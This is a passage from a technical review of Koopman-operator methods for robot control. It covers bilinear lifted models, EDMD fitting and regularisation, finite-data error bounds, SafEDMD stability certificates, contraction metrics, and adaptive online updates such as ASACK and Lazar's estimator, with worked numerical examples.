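With a = 0.9 and no input, x₁² goes from 1 to 0.81, whether x₁ starts at 1 or at −1. An input of u = 0.5 takes it to 1.96 from x₁ = 1 but to 0.16 from x₁ = −1, so the same input adds 1.15 in the first case and subtracts 0.65 in the second. A linear model, z⁺ = Az + Bu, can't reproduce this because Bu adds the same amount in both cases.

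A bilinear model also includes products of the inputs and the lifted state:

z⁺ = Az + B₀u + Σ uᵢBᵢz.

The bilinear model captures the term 2a·x₁·u and leaves an error of u², which is 0.25 here. With u = 0.05, its error would be only 0.0025, while a linear model would still miss a term of ±0.09.

The u² term appears because the controller holds its input constant during each time step. In continuous time, the rate of change of x₁² is 2x₁ẋ₁, which contains x₁u but no u². Over a short step Δt, the x₁u term contributes an amount proportional to Δt, and the u² term contributes an amount proportional to Δt². Faster sampling therefore makes the bilinear model nearly exact, but the linear model still gets the main effect of the input wrong.

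If the motor pushes on x₂ instead, the linear model stays exact, because no function in the dictionary is nonlinear in x₂. Mezić and colleagues give the general condition, which is that a linear change of coordinates must split the state into two parts. The input may act only on the first part, which must evolve linearly apart from terms that depend on the second part. The second part must have a finite exact lifting of its own. A motor-driven pendulum doesn't meet this condition, because the torque changes the speed and then the angle, and the effect of gravity depends on the sine of the angle.

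Mezić and colleagues also describe a more general form, z⁺ = A(u)z, in which the matrix entries can be any functions of the input. With a constant 1 added to the dictionary, this form describes the first example exactly, including its u² term. The planner then has to search over inputs that can affect the prediction in arbitrary nonlinear ways.

Engineers still use linear models widely because they make planning easy. With linear predictions, a quadratic cost and linear constraints, each MPC step is a convex problem. In a bilinear model, future inputs multiply future states, so the problem is no longer convex. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of Koopman-based control*, cite successful linear controllers for soft robots and drones, but warn that such controllers have no closed-loop guarantee and may fail in practice. They recommend bilinear models when a safety proof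 is needed.

### Fitting the model to data

Extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD) is the usual way to find the matrices. The engineer chooses a dictionary, records pairs of successive states, and lifts both states in each pair. Least squares then finds the matrix that best predicts the second lifted state from the first. Including x itself in the dictionary makes it easy to read the predicted state from z.

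With an input, the lifted state and the input go into one vector v = (z, u), called the regressor. The best linear fit is

[A B] = (Σ z⁺vᵀ) G⁻¹, where G = Σ vvᵀ

and the sums run over the recorded steps. G is the Gramian, which shows which directions the data cover. For a bilinear model, the engineer adds the products uᵢz to v and solves the same kind of problem.

The formula uses the inverse of G, which may not exist. If a controller always applies u = −0.5x, every regressor (x, −0.5x) lies on one line, and G has no inverse. This is the gripper problem from the first section, where the data determine only a − 0.5b. If the input differs slightly from −0.5x, the inverse exists but has very large entries, so a little sensor noise can change the model a lot.

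Beier, Hoischen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Linear Operator Learning for Control Systems*, analyse this as an inverse problem, which means recovering a cause from its measured effects. Such a problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data. Least squares can fail the last condition because it multiplies errors along each direction by 1/λ, where λ is now the corresponding eigenvalue of G. Regularisation uses 1/(λ + γ) instead, or ignores directions with a small λ. For λ = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the factor drops from 1,000 to about 10. The drawback is that regularisation pulls the model towards zero in directions that the data barely cover, so the model may predict a weak response only because there is too little data. Beier and colleagues argue that several common estimators are ill-posed or less accurate than they could be.

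Autoencoders use neural networks to learn the dictionary. An encoder network computes z from x, a matrix advances z by one step, and a decoder network turns the result back into a state. Training adjusts all three to reduce the error in reconstructing x and the prediction error, usually measured over several time steps. Without the reconstruction term, the encoder could make the prediction error zero by outputting z = 0 for every state.

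A low training loss is weak evidence of a good lifting. Mezić and colleagues point out that two dictionaries spanning the same set of functions can have different losses. For instance, dividing a badly predicted function by ten cuts its squared error by a factor of 100 without improving the model. Learning the dictionary also complicates the statistics, because the usual error bounds assume that the engineer fixed the dictionary before collecting the data.

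### Too few functions or too little data

The total error consists of projection error, which occurs when the dictionary cannot express the next values of its own functions, and estimation error, which comes from limited data. Suppose an engineer models x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ using only the function x, so the model is x⁺ = kx. Fitting k to measurements at x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 gives 0.57. Unlimited data spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1 would give 0.8, so the difference of 0.23 is estimation error.

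The rest is projection error, which more data cannot remove. At x = 0.9, the best model predicts 0.72 when the true next value is 0.81, and at x = 0.2 it predicts 0.16 when the true next value is 0.10.

A larger dictionary can increase a Koopman model's worst-case error. Mezić and colleagues measure a dictionary's quality by invariance proximity, the largest relative one-step error over all combinations of its functions. For the system x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.4(sin x₂ + x₁²) + 0.01x₂², the dictionary (1, x₁, x₂, x₁²) has a worst-case error of 4.8%. Adding x₂² raises it to 82.3%, mainly because the next value of x₂² contains the product x₁²·sin x₂, which the dictionary represents badly.

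The higher figure describes the worst function in the dictionary, which may not be one the controller needs. With enough data, the extra function cannot worsen the average one-step prediction of x₂. But the second step uses the predicted value of x₂², so the error in that value affects the next prediction of x₂. The predicted x₂² may also no longer equal the square of the predicted x₂. A common remedy is to read off the predicted state every few steps and lift it again.

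Mezić and colleagues compared one-step and long-trajectory predictions on the Duffing oscillator, a standard test system with two stable equilibria. They built three models from 25 pairs of states, each with a different dictionary: polynomials up to degree four, 100 random sine and cosine functions, and 100 bump-shaped functions centred on different states. All three models roughly located both equilibria. The polynomial model had the smallest average one-step error but predicted long trajectories poorly. MPC needs accurate predictions over its whole horizon, so an engineer who compared only one-step errors would have picked the wrong model.

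### Error bounds and how they scale

Finite-data bounds limit the estimation error for a given number of samples. For a dictionary of q functions, the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε in the fitted matrix, except with probability p, grows as

q²/(p·ε²).

Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, and so does doubling the size of the dictionary. The basic result assumes independent samples, but a working robot records successive states along a trajectory. Versions for long trajectories need further assumptions, for example that the trajectory eventually covers the relevant states thoroughly.

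These bounds compare the fitted model with the best model that the dictionary allows, which may itself be poor. According to Strässer and colleagues, the bounds on the full error of ordinary EDMD hold only on average over the state space, in a least-squares sense. Such a bound is of little use to a robot near an obstacle, because the error could be large there.

Kernel EDMD gives an error bound at every state. It places one function at each data point, often a smooth bump that fades with distance. The bound depends on the fill distance, the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest data point. With the smoothness parameter of the bumps set to 1, the bound is proportional to the fill distance raised to the power 1.5, so halving the distance cuts the bound by a factor of 2.8. In a ten-dimensional state space, however, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many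 data points. The method also requires smooth dynamics, and Strässer and colleagues concede that the constants in such bounds may be hard to compute for an unknown system.

For stability, the form of the error bound matters as well as its size. Suppose the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.8x + e, where e is the model error. If |e| ≤ 0.1|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x|, and the state converges to zero. If we know only that |e| ≤ 0.1, a constant error of 0.1 can hold the state at 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. This bound therefore guarantees convergence only to the interval [−0.5, 0.5].

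The proportional bound is not tighter everywhere. At x = 2 it permits an error of 0.2, twice as much as the constant bound. Its advantage is that the permitted error vanishes at the target, which is why Strässer and colleagues build their stability proofs on bounds of the form

|r| ≤ c_x|z| + c_u|u|,

where r is the error in the predicted lifted state.

This proportional bound requires the model to be exact at the target. The engineer has to know a state and an input at which the machine stays still, and choose coordinates in which both are zero. An unknown load on a robot arm breaks this assumption because it changes the torque needed to hold the arm in place. With the old torque the arm sags, so the model has an error even at z = 0 and u = 0, and no proportional bound around the old equilibrium can hold. Until the controller has learned the new holding torque, the analysis can guarantee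 convergence only to a ball around the target.

### From an error bound to a stable closed loop

A model with one lifted state shows how feedback design uses the bound. Let z⁺ = 1.2z + u + r, which is unstable without control, and let the controller apply u = −kz. Then

|z⁺| ≤ (|1.2 − k| + c_x + c_u·k)·|z|.

The closed loop is stable if the factor in brackets is below 1. With c_x = c_u = 0.1 and a gain of k = 1.2, the factor is 0.22. If c_u is 0.9 instead, the same gain gives 1.18, and no other gain makes it smaller, because stronger feedback also increases the possible error. The true system may still be stable under one of these gains, but the engineer needs a better model to prove it.

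SafEDMD (stability- and feedback-oriented EDMD) extends this reasoning to bilinear models with many states. Its experiments hold the input constant during each time step. One data set uses zero input, and each of the others sets a single input to 1 and the rest to zero, so an arm with seven motors needs eight data sets. EDMD fits a matrix to each data set, and the model interpolates between these matrices for any other input. The interpolation error is at most proportional to Δt² if the input enters the equations of motion linearly. Strässer and colleagues add that engineers can also construct suitable data sets from measurements with varied inputs.

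The resulting constants in the estimation part of the proportional bound scale as 1/√(p·s) + Δt², where s is the number of samples in each set and p is again the probability that the bound fails. Because of the Δt² term, bringing the bound to zero requires faster sampling as well as more data.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The target is a known equilibrium, and every function in the dictionary is zero there.
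- The dictionary includes the state, or at least makes it possible to reconstruct it.
- The samples cover the region in which the guarantee should apply.
- The projection error has a proportional bound of its own.

SafEDMD does not supply the last of these. Many papers on Koopman control assume an invariant dictionary, which would satisfy that requirement with zero projection error, but Strässer and colleagues say that real systems hardly ever have one. Rigorous bounds with noisy measurements also remain an open problem.

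Given the error bound, a solver searches for a feedback rule and a Lyapunov function V that decreases for every error the bound allows. The first version of the method treats the products uᵢz as additional uncertainty within a chosen region, so the search becomes a convex problem with linear matrix inequalities. If the solver finds a solution, every trajectory of the real nonlinear system that starts in a certain level set of V stays there and converges exponentially to the target, with the same probability as the error bound. The level set must lie inside the sampled region, and also inside the safe set for the proof to cover safety.

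Treating known products as uncertainty makes the certified region small. A later version handles the products directly with sum-of-squares programming, which gives a larger region and tolerates larger errors. Computation limits both versions. For the matrix-inequality method, it grows as q⁶, where q is the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary multiplies the computation by 64.

Kernel EDMD can fill the gap in SafEDMD, since its proportional bound also covers the projection error and holds with certainty. But it uses one lifted function per data point, so with 1,000 points q⁶ is 10¹⁸, which is far too large for this kind of design. For now, engineers have to choose between a small model with an incomplete bound and a model that has a complete bound but is often too large to use.

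Strässer and colleagues see room for improvement because, in numerical tests, the error bound holds with much less data than the theory requires. If a controller relied on this observation, its error bound would be supported by good evidence but no longer proven.

### When a lifting proves contraction

An exact lifting also gives a contraction metric, which is otherwise hard to find. Contraction here again means state contraction. Yi and Manchester (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Contraction and Koopman Approaches for Nonlinear Stability*, prove this for systems ẋ = f(x) under three hypotheses:

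1. The lifted state obeys ż = Az exactly, and every solution of this linear system decays exponentially to zero.
2. The matrix of slopes Φ = ∂ψ/∂x has full column rank at every state, so that any small gap in x also appears in z.
3. ΦᵀΦ stays between two positive multiples of the identity matrix.

The system then contracts, with the metric

M(x) = Φ(x)ᵀPΦ(x), where AᵀP + PA = −I.

A small gap δx becomes δz = Φδx in the lifted coordinates and follows the linear rule there, so its size δzᵀPδz shrinks exponentially. Because this size equals δxᵀMδx, the original gap shrinks as well.

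The system ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁² is a continuous-time system similar to the first example. The dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²) is exact because x₁² decays at rate 2. Solving a single linear equation for P gives a metric with diagonal entries ½ + 4x₁²/3 and ½ and off-diagonal entries x₁/3, with a certified contraction rate of 0.83. The third hypothesis holds only on a bounded region, because ΦᵀΦ contains the term 4x₁². As long as |x₁| ≤ 1, the formula from the previous section gives a tube of radius 2.6D.

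Yi and Manchester also prove a converse. If a system without inputs contracts on a bounded, closed region and its trajectories stay there, then a finite lifting exists on that region that satisfies the first two hypotheses. The lifting may need very few functions. For x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, no finite set of powers of x forms an exact dictionary, but one function is enough. Let φ(x) be the limit, as k grows, of 2ᵏ times the state reached from x after k steps, so that φ halves at every step. For example, φ(0.5) is about 0.714, and one step later the state is 0.3125 and φ is about 0.357. However, computing φ requires f, which a learning controller doesn't know. The function also grows without limit as x approaches 1, the edge of the region of attraction.

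Fan, Yi and colleagues (2024) extend the equivalence to discrete time in *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* and use it to learn models that are stable by construction. They point out that a model fitted to a stable system can still be unstable because of noise or a poor dictionary. If a state is multiplied by 0.98 at each step but the fitted model uses 1.01, then after 100 steps the model predicts 2.7 times the initial value instead of 0.13 times.

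One type of Koopman model consists of a lifting map, a matrix A whose eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1, and a map back to the state. A is a function of free parameters, chosen so that every parameter value gives a stable matrix. With one state, a = tanh θ would do this. Standard neural-network training can then adjust the parameters without a separate stability constraint. In simulations, these models did better than earlier ones without the stability guarantee.

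The discrete-time converse requires f to be invertible, with |x| ≤ c₁ + c₂|f(x)| for some constants, and the slope of f to be below both 1 and 1/c₂. If these conditions apply over the whole state space, as printed, they exclude even x⁺ = 0.5x, whose slope is exactly 0.5 but would have to be below 0.5 because c₂ must be at least 2. Yet this system has an exact lifting, namely x itself. The theorem is therefore too narrow to show that the models can represent every contracting system. Stability by construction is also a property of the model only. If the real machine is unstable, training will still return a stable model, and the mismatch has to show up in the error bound.

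*Koopman Operator for Stability Analysis* (Tang and Ye, 2025) aims to determine from data whether an equilibrium is stable. This is difficult with a common type of kernel that places a bump of equal size at every state, because the operator then has a norm of at least 1 whether or not the system is stable. Tang and Ye multiply this kernel by xᵀx′ so that the functions become smaller near the equilibrium. They prove that, under smoothness and invertibility conditions, the operator's spectrum (the counterpart of a matrix's eigenvalues) then lies inside the unit circle if the equilibrium is stable. Their method still requires knowing where the equilibrium is.

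### Systems with several equilibria

Some systems have no exact finite lifting, whatever functions the engineer chooses. Liu, Ozay and Sontag have studied this obstruction for systems whose trajectories can end in different places. The system ẋ = x − x³ from the previous section is a simple example. It ends at 1 if it starts above zero, ends at −1 if it starts below zero, and stays at 0 if it starts there.

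Suppose a continuous lifting map ψ turned the system into a finite-dimensional linear one. Each lifted trajectory would then converge to ψ(−1), ψ(0) or ψ(1). In a finite-dimensional linear system, the limit of a convergent trajectory depends continuously on its starting point, so the limit would have to vary continuously as the starting point x moved from −1 to 1. Because the limit can take only three values, it would have to stay constant. The lifting would therefore assign the same z to all three equilibria, and no decoder could distinguish them.

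One reply is to use discontinuous functions. A function that equals 1 on one side of the boundary between two regions of attraction and 0 on the other never changes along a trajectory, so it follows a linear rule exactly. Mezić and colleagues approximated such a function for the Duffing oscillator with smooth dictionaries and used its sign to map the regions of attraction. The three types of dictionary gave very similar maps. But even for this two-state system, the results were reliable only with 10,000 samples and large dictionaries. The smooth approximation is also least certain at the boundary, where a wrong sign would send the controller towards the wrong equilibrium.

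The approach in Strässer and colleagues' overview avoids the problem by certifying a region around a single equilibrium, where an approximate model with an error bound is enough. Feedback can also remove the extra equilibria. For example, with u = −2x, the system ẋ = x − x³ + u becomes ẋ = −x − x³, which contracts towards zero from every starting point. Koopman-based control therefore remains possible, even though no single finite model with a continuous lifting can represent the uncontrolled system exactly over its whole range.

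Researchers still disagree about how complete the theory is. Tang and Ye wrote in 2025 that Koopman-based control lacks a solid foundation. Mezić and colleagues maintain in their 2026 overview that Koopman theory can rigorously verify everything that a certain type of data-driven MPC requires of its model. Their claim rests on kernel bounds for smooth systems with a known equilibrium and dense data. An arm that has just picked up an unknown load has noisy sensors, a shifted equilibrium, and data from only a few paths. The theory does not yet cover that case, even if the controller keeps its model fixed while the arm moves.

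## Updating the model during operation

ASACK (Adaptive Safe Active Continual Koopman learning), which Sah and colleagues published as a preprint in May 2026, updates only part of its Koopman model. Before operation, an autoencoder learns the lifting map ψ, the matrices A and B, and a linear decoder C from data recorded under normal conditions. During operation, the controller corrects W = [A, B] at every step and keeps ψ and C fixed. In this section, "contraction" means parameter-error contraction unless the text says state contraction.

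With ψ fixed, the prediction is linear in the unknown entries of W, so each update takes little more than a matrix multiplication. Retraining ψ would mean training a neural network within every control step. Keeping ψ fixed assumes that the old lifted functions, with a different W, still describe the machine when its load changes. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a severe enough change violates this assumption, and that some error then remains however long the controller learns. They also use a linear model rather than a bilinear one, and Lazar (2026) notes in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors* that linear models have an error floor even with infinitely many lifted functions.

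### The update rule and its error

Let W* be the true matrix, Ŵ the current estimate and E = W* − Ŵ the error. With the regressor v = (z, u), the system follows z⁺ = W*v, the model predicts Ŵv, and the prediction is off by Ev. The controller stores the last w regressors as the columns of a matrix V. It recomputes the prediction for each of them with the current Ŵ and stores the prediction errors as the columns of a matrix P. The update is

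Ŵ⁺ = Ŵ + ηPΓVᵀ,

where η is the step size and the diagonal matrix Γ gives older samples less weight. This is one step of gradient descent on the weighted squared prediction errors in the window. Sah and colleagues say that the rule reduces to recursive least squares when the true system is constant, but that method also rescales the correction by an inverse Gramian, which this rule never does.

If W* was constant over the window and the sensors are exact, then P = EV. With the Gramian G = VΓVᵀ, the update becomes Ŵ⁺ = Ŵ + ηEG. The true matrix may meanwhile have changed by Δ, so

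E⁺ = E(I − ηG) + Δ.

Each eigenvector of G is a direction in the space of regressors. The update multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − ηg, where g is the eigenvalue. If the recent data have no component along the direction, g is zero and the error does not change.

In the gripper example from the first section, the true parameters are a = 1 and b = 1, the controller always applies u = −0.5x, and the estimates start at a = 2 and b = 2. Every regressor lies along (1, −0.5), so the update can only change the estimates in that direction. They converge to a = 1.6 and b = 2.2. The prediction error vanishes because the estimates now give the correct value of a − 0.5b, but the estimate of b has moved further from its true value.

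To get a rate, let ρ be the largest value of |1 − ηg| over all eigenvalues of G, and let ν be the most that W* can change in one step. Sizes are Frobenius norms, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Then ‖E⁺‖ ≤ ρ‖E‖ + ν, and if ρ is a constant below 1 that holds at every step, repeating this k times gives Theorem 1 of the ASACK paper:

‖E_k‖ ≤ ρᵏ‖E₀‖ + ν(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

The bound on the error therefore approaches ν/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, ν = 0.01 and an initial error of 1, the bound after 20 steps is 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21, and its limit is 0.1. If the system does not drift, the limit is zero.

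The value of ρ depends on how evenly the data cover the directions. If the largest eigenvalue of G is κ times the smallest, the best possible step size gives ρ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This is 0.9 for κ = 19 and 0.998 for κ = 1,000. With ρ = 0.998, the same drift allows a lasting error of 5, five times the initial error.

The step size η must also stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G. Suppose η times that eigenvalue is 0.9, and the arm then moves so fast that its regressors double in length. G quadruples, the product becomes 3.6, and each update multiplies the error along the corresponding eigenvector by −2.6. A constant η must therefore be small enough for the largest regressors the arm will ever produce, which makes learning slow when the arm moves gently. Sah and colleagues report no values for η, ρ or ν.

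### A window of ten samples

Theorem 1 requires every eigenvalue of G to be positive at every step. But G is a sum of w outer products, so its rank is at most w. The ASACK paper lists a window of 10 samples for all four of its robots but does not compare this window size with the length of the regressor. The comparison below uses the paper's listed dimensions and assumes that the TurtleBot3's inputs are its forward speed and turning rate.

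| Robot | Lifted states | Inputs | Directions to learn | Directions with no correction in a given step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3R arm (three joints) | 17 | 3 | 20 | at least 10 |
| Planar quadrotor | 17 | 2 | 19 | at least 9 |
| Franka Research 3 arm | 73 | 7 | 80 | at least 70 |
| TurtleBot3 | 14 | 2 | 16 | at least 6 |

On every robot, G has zero eigenvalues at every step, so ρ cannot be below 1 and the hypothesis of Theorem 1 fails. This is true for the TurtleBot3 regardless of its inputs, because its lifted states alone outnumber the samples. A weaker result from the same paper still holds. With a small enough step size, only the drift can increase the error, so ‖E_k‖ ≤ ‖E₀‖ + kν. With the numbers above, this bound is 1.2 after 20 steps instead of 0.21, and it keeps growing.

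The updates may still work well. The prediction error Ev depends only on the error along the current regressor, and the update corrects the error along the directions the robot has just used. The rapid fall in prediction error that Sah and colleagues report in their experiments is therefore compatible with a low-rank G. It is also weak evidence that W has converged, for the same reason that the gripper's perfect predictions gave little information about b.

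### Excitation over a longer interval

The classical form of persistent excitation is less demanding. It requires that, for some T and some constant c > 0, the sum of the matrices vvᵀ over any T consecutive steps is at least cI. The data may miss a direction at some steps, as long as every T consecutive steps together cover all directions.

This condition is enough for contraction over the whole interval. Without drift, and with a small enough η, an error can keep its full size for T steps only if it lies in a direction that every G in the interval maps to zero. The sum of the vvᵀ would then map that direction to zero too, which the condition rules out. The product of the T factors I − ηG therefore has a norm ρ_T below 1, even if each factor has norm 1.

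The drift can add as much as Tν to the error during the interval, so the bound on the limiting error becomes Tν/(1 − ρ_T). This repairs the theorem for the 3R arm but gives a looser bound. Suppose the arm's regressors pass through 20 perpendicular directions in turn, and each update removes 10% of the error along every direction in the window. A regressor stays in the window for 10 steps, so a full cycle of 20 steps multiplies the error in each direction by 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. With ν = 0.01, the limit is 0.2/0.65 = 0.31, three times the value from Theorem 1. The same pattern on the Franka arm takes 80 steps per cycle and gives a limit of 1.2, which is larger than the initial error of 1.

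Real motion is much less varied than this. Over a small movement, a smooth lifting map is nearly linear, so ψ(x) ≈ ψ(x₀) + Φ(x − x₀), where Φ is the matrix of ψ's slopes at x₀. The 3R arm has six state variables, so its regressors near a single posture span only about 10 directions: one for ψ(x₀), six for the state and three for the inputs. More samples near that posture barely help. To cover the other 10 directions, the arm has to move far enough for the curvature of ψ to show. ASACK's planner rewards inputs that spread the regressors out, but it can choose only from plans that satisfy the safety constraints.

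Another remedy is concurrent learning, which stores informative past regressors and includes them in each update, so the data have to cover every direction only once. Lazar classes ASACK with these methods and considers their conditions, as well as persistent excitation itself, difficult to enforce in closed loop. Stored samples also go out of date. If the arm puts down its load, samples recorded earlier pull the model towards the dynamics of the loaded arm.

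### Drift and noise inside the window

The step P = EV is exact only if W* stays constant over the whole window. Theorem 1 then lets W* change at every step, and the two assumptions conflict. A case with one unknown parameter shows by how much. Let z⁺ = bu with u = 1 throughout, a window of 10 equally weighted samples and η = 0.01. Then G = 10 and ρ = 0.9. If b grows by ν at each step, the samples in the window reflect values of b that are on average 4.5 steps old. The true recursion is

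E⁺ = 0.9E + 0.45ν + ν,

where 0.45ν is the effect of the old samples. With ν = 0.01, the error settles at 0.145, although Theorem 1 says it cannot end up above 0.1. A longer window would give G a higher rank but would make this lag worse. With 20 samples and the same ρ, the error would settle at 0.195.

The recursion also omits sensor noise. If each measurement of z in this example is 0.05 too high, the estimate of b ends up 0.05 too high, even without drift. In a lifted model, the noise also passes through ψ into the regressor. Lazar points out that the noise is then generally neither Gaussian nor independent of the regressor, so averaging over many samples may not remove it. Both omissions can be repaired because each adds a bounded term to Δ, but the constant in Theorem 1 would have to be larger and would depend on the window length, the noise and the size of the regressors.

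### Returning to the offline model

Recursive least squares, the standard alternative to a gradient step, keeps a covariance matrix that measures the uncertainty in each direction of parameter space. To follow a changing system, it usually discounts old data by dividing this matrix by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. In a direction without new data, nothing offsets the division, so with a factor of 0.98 the covariance grows 24,000-fold in 500 steps. Control engineers call this growth covariance windup. It makes the parameters shift to fit the next measurement in that direction almost exactly, including its noise.

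Lazar avoids windup by forgetting towards the model that engineers identified offline. After each measurement, the estimate K and its covariance C_K change as follows:

K ← K₀ + s(K − K₀) and C_K ← s²C_K + (1 − s²)Q,

where K₀ is the offline matrix, Q its assumed covariance and s a persistence factor just below 1. The new covariance is a weighted average of the old one and Q, so it always stays between (1 − s²)Q and Q. It can neither grow without limit nor become so small that learning stops. The method also divides out the size of the regressor, which removes the difficulty of choosing one step size for both fast and gentle motion.

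Lazar proves that the parameter error stays bounded for any sequence of regressors, so no excitation is necessary. The bound depends on how far the true system is from the offline model, how fast it changes, and how large the noise and remaining model error are. The error does not generally go to zero. In a direction without data, it returns to the error of the offline model. With s = 0.99, the estimate loses 63% of its learned correction in such a direction in 100 steps. If an arm holds its load still for a while, the estimate therefore loses much of the correction learned from moving it. Even in a well-covered direction, if each measurement removes 10% of the error, about 9% of the offline model's error remains.

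This estimator had the lowest overall tracking error of those Lazar compared in simulations of an academic example, a differential-drive robot and a power system. All three systems changed during operation, and the data contained little excitation. The approach suits a robot that usually works near its original conditions. If the load changes permanently, the pull towards K₀ keeps introducing error, and a method such as ASACK's would be better if its data were rich enough.

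### Learning from the tracking error

A controller can follow its path without ever identifying the system. Lopez and Slotine (2019), in *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, combine state contraction with an update driven by the tracking error. They consider systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + B(x)[u − φ(x)ᵀθ],

where φ contains known functions and θ the unknown parameters. The uncertainty acts through the same channels as the input, a property called matching. An unknown load on an arm with a motor at every joint fits this description, because the motors can cancel the extra torque directly. A sideways gust on a planar quadrotor does not, because the quadrotor has to tilt before it can push back.

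The controller takes the feedback that a control contraction metric provides for the known part of the system and adds φᵀθ̂ to cancel the estimated uncertainty. The estimate changes according to

dθ̂/dt = −Γ_a φBᵀMγ′(1).

Here Γ_a sets the speed of adaptation, M is the contraction metric, and γ′(1) is the tangent vector at the end of the shortest path from the planned state to the real one. When the robot's real state matches the planned state, γ′(1) is zero and adaptation stops.

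Lopez and Slotine prove that the tracking error goes to zero. They do not need persistent excitation, and the parameters need not converge. Take ẋ = u − θx with target zero, feedback u = −x + θ̂x and the update dθ̂/dt = −x². If e is the error θ̂ − θ, then

ẋ = (e − 1)x and ė = −x²,

and the quantity (e − 1)² + x² never changes. Starting from x = 1 and e = 2, the state first moves away from the target, up to 1.41, and then returns to zero. The parameter error ends at −0.41 and stays there.

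The initial excursion matters if there is a wall at 1.2. To limit it, Lopez and Slotine assume that each parameter lies in a known range and add a feedback term with gain κ_f. The tracking error then obeys

|x − x_d| ≤ R|x(0) − x_d(0)|e^(−λt) + R·√(m/(4κ_fλ))·Θ·√(1 − e^(−2λt)),

where x_d is the planned trajectory, R is the overshoot constant of the metric, m is the number of inputs and Θ is the combined width of the parameter ranges. With R = 1, λ = 1, one input, κ_f = 5 and Θ = 2, the last term is at most 0.45. Raising κ_f to 20 halves it, but the stronger feedback demands larger inputs. The bound uses the ranges known in advance, so a better estimate θ̂ does not narrow it. The tube shrinks only if the controller can rule out part of the original ranges.

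For unmatched uncertainty, the metric has to depend on the parameters, so a sudden update to their estimates can increase the measured tracking error even if the robot has not moved. *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Lopez and Slotine, 2020) handles this by adjusting the speed of learning. The controller slows adaptation when the change in the estimate would increase the measured distance, and may speed it up when the change would reduce it. The proof requires a suitable metric, or a Lyapunov function, for every possible parameter value. The state then converges to its target, but the parameter error is only guaranteed to stay bounded. In 100 simulations of a three-state system with random starting states and parameters, all runs converged with adaptation, while 11% diverged without it.

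Gessow and Lopez (2023), in *Adaptive Robust Control Contraction Metrics*, keep the estimator separate from the controller and derive a bound for the period in which the model is changing. They limit how strongly the metric may depend on each of the p parameters with a constant μ. The squared distance to the planned path then shrinks at the rate

λ − pμ|dθ̂/dt|,

apart from a term proportional to the squared parameter error. With λ = 2, four parameters and μ = 0.5, an estimate that moves at 0.5 per second cuts the rate from 2 to 1. At 1 per second the guarantee is gone. Fast learning therefore weakens state contraction for a time, in exchange for a more accurate model later. (The paper's final formula applies this rate to the distance itself. Taking the square root halves it.)

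The guarantee requires an estimator whose parameter error never increases, and the tracking error goes to zero only if the parameter error does. ASACK's rule keeps the parameter error from increasing when the true system is constant, the measurements are exact and the step size is small enough. In their simulation, Gessow and Lopez moved the four parameters along a straight line to their true values between the third and seventh second, instead of running an estimator. The tracking error then went to zero, while a controller with fixed parameters kept a small lasting error. This confirms the bound for good estimates, but it does not show whether the closed loop would produce the data needed to find them.

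### Updating more than the matrices

Several Koopman methods learn more than a correction to A and B, or learn that correction with a different tool. *Adaptive Koopman Embedding for Robust Control of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Singh, Sah and Keshavan, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind ASACK, keeps the offline model and adds a neural network that learns the mismatch. According to Uchida and Duraisamy (2024), in *Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Dynamics Using Online Adaptive Koopman Operators*, the network outputs corrections to A and B. Training reduces the prediction error on recent data. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to the true matrices is not guaranteed, and that after a sudden change there is time for only a few training steps before the next command is due.

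Uchida and Duraisamy update the lifting map, A, B and the decoder together. This can help if the old lifted functions no longer suit the changed system, a case that ASACK excludes by keeping its lifting fixed. At each step, they train the model on a batch of stored measurements to reduce the error in the predicted state and lifted state. Training a deep network on such a small and changing data set is often unstable, so they use soft updates, a technique from reinforcement learning in which one copy of the model slowly follows another. If the slow copy moves 1% of the way towards the other at each step, it covers about 63% of a sudden change after 100 steps. The method did well in simulations of a standard nonlinear system, but Sah and colleagues note that it too lacks a proof of parameter convergence.

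If the lifting is trainable, a safety proof that relies on the true parameters would first have to define them, because infinitely many parameter values give the same predictions. For any invertible matrix S, replacing z by Sz, A by SAS⁻¹, B by SB and C by CS⁻¹ leaves every predicted state unchanged. Prediction error is therefore the natural measure for such a model, and a safety proof would need to bound it in places the robot has not yet visited.

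*No-Regret Model Predictive Control with Online Learning of Koopman Operators* (2025) also keeps a known model and uses Koopman functions only for the residual dynamics, the motion that model misses. In online learning, "no regret" generally means that the average performance loss relative to a chosen benchmark goes to zero. This guarantee applies to accumulated performance, so it does not ensure that the learned parameters are correct or limit the error at a particular step.

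Another option is to grow the model. *Continual Learning and Lifting of Koopman Dynamics for Linear Control of Legged Robots* (2024) adds lifted functions over time. Sah and colleagues credit it with a proof that the approximation error decreases, but object that each addition makes the planning problem larger. Each addition also creates more directions that the data must cover, which would worsen the data shortage in ASACK's ten-sample window.

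*MetaKoopman* (Selim, Bhat and Johansson, 2026) needs less new data because it learns in advance how the Koopman matrices tend to vary. Training across many environments produces a probability distribution over these matrices. During operation, a closed-form Bayesian formula combines this distribution with new measurements, without iterative training. According to Sah and colleagues, the method requires the new conditions to lie within the range of the training environments. For example, if a model was trained with loads of up to 2 kg and the arm picked up 5 kg, the model's estimate would have no sound basis, and the controller may be unable to detect this beforehand.

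## Choosing inputs that produce informative data

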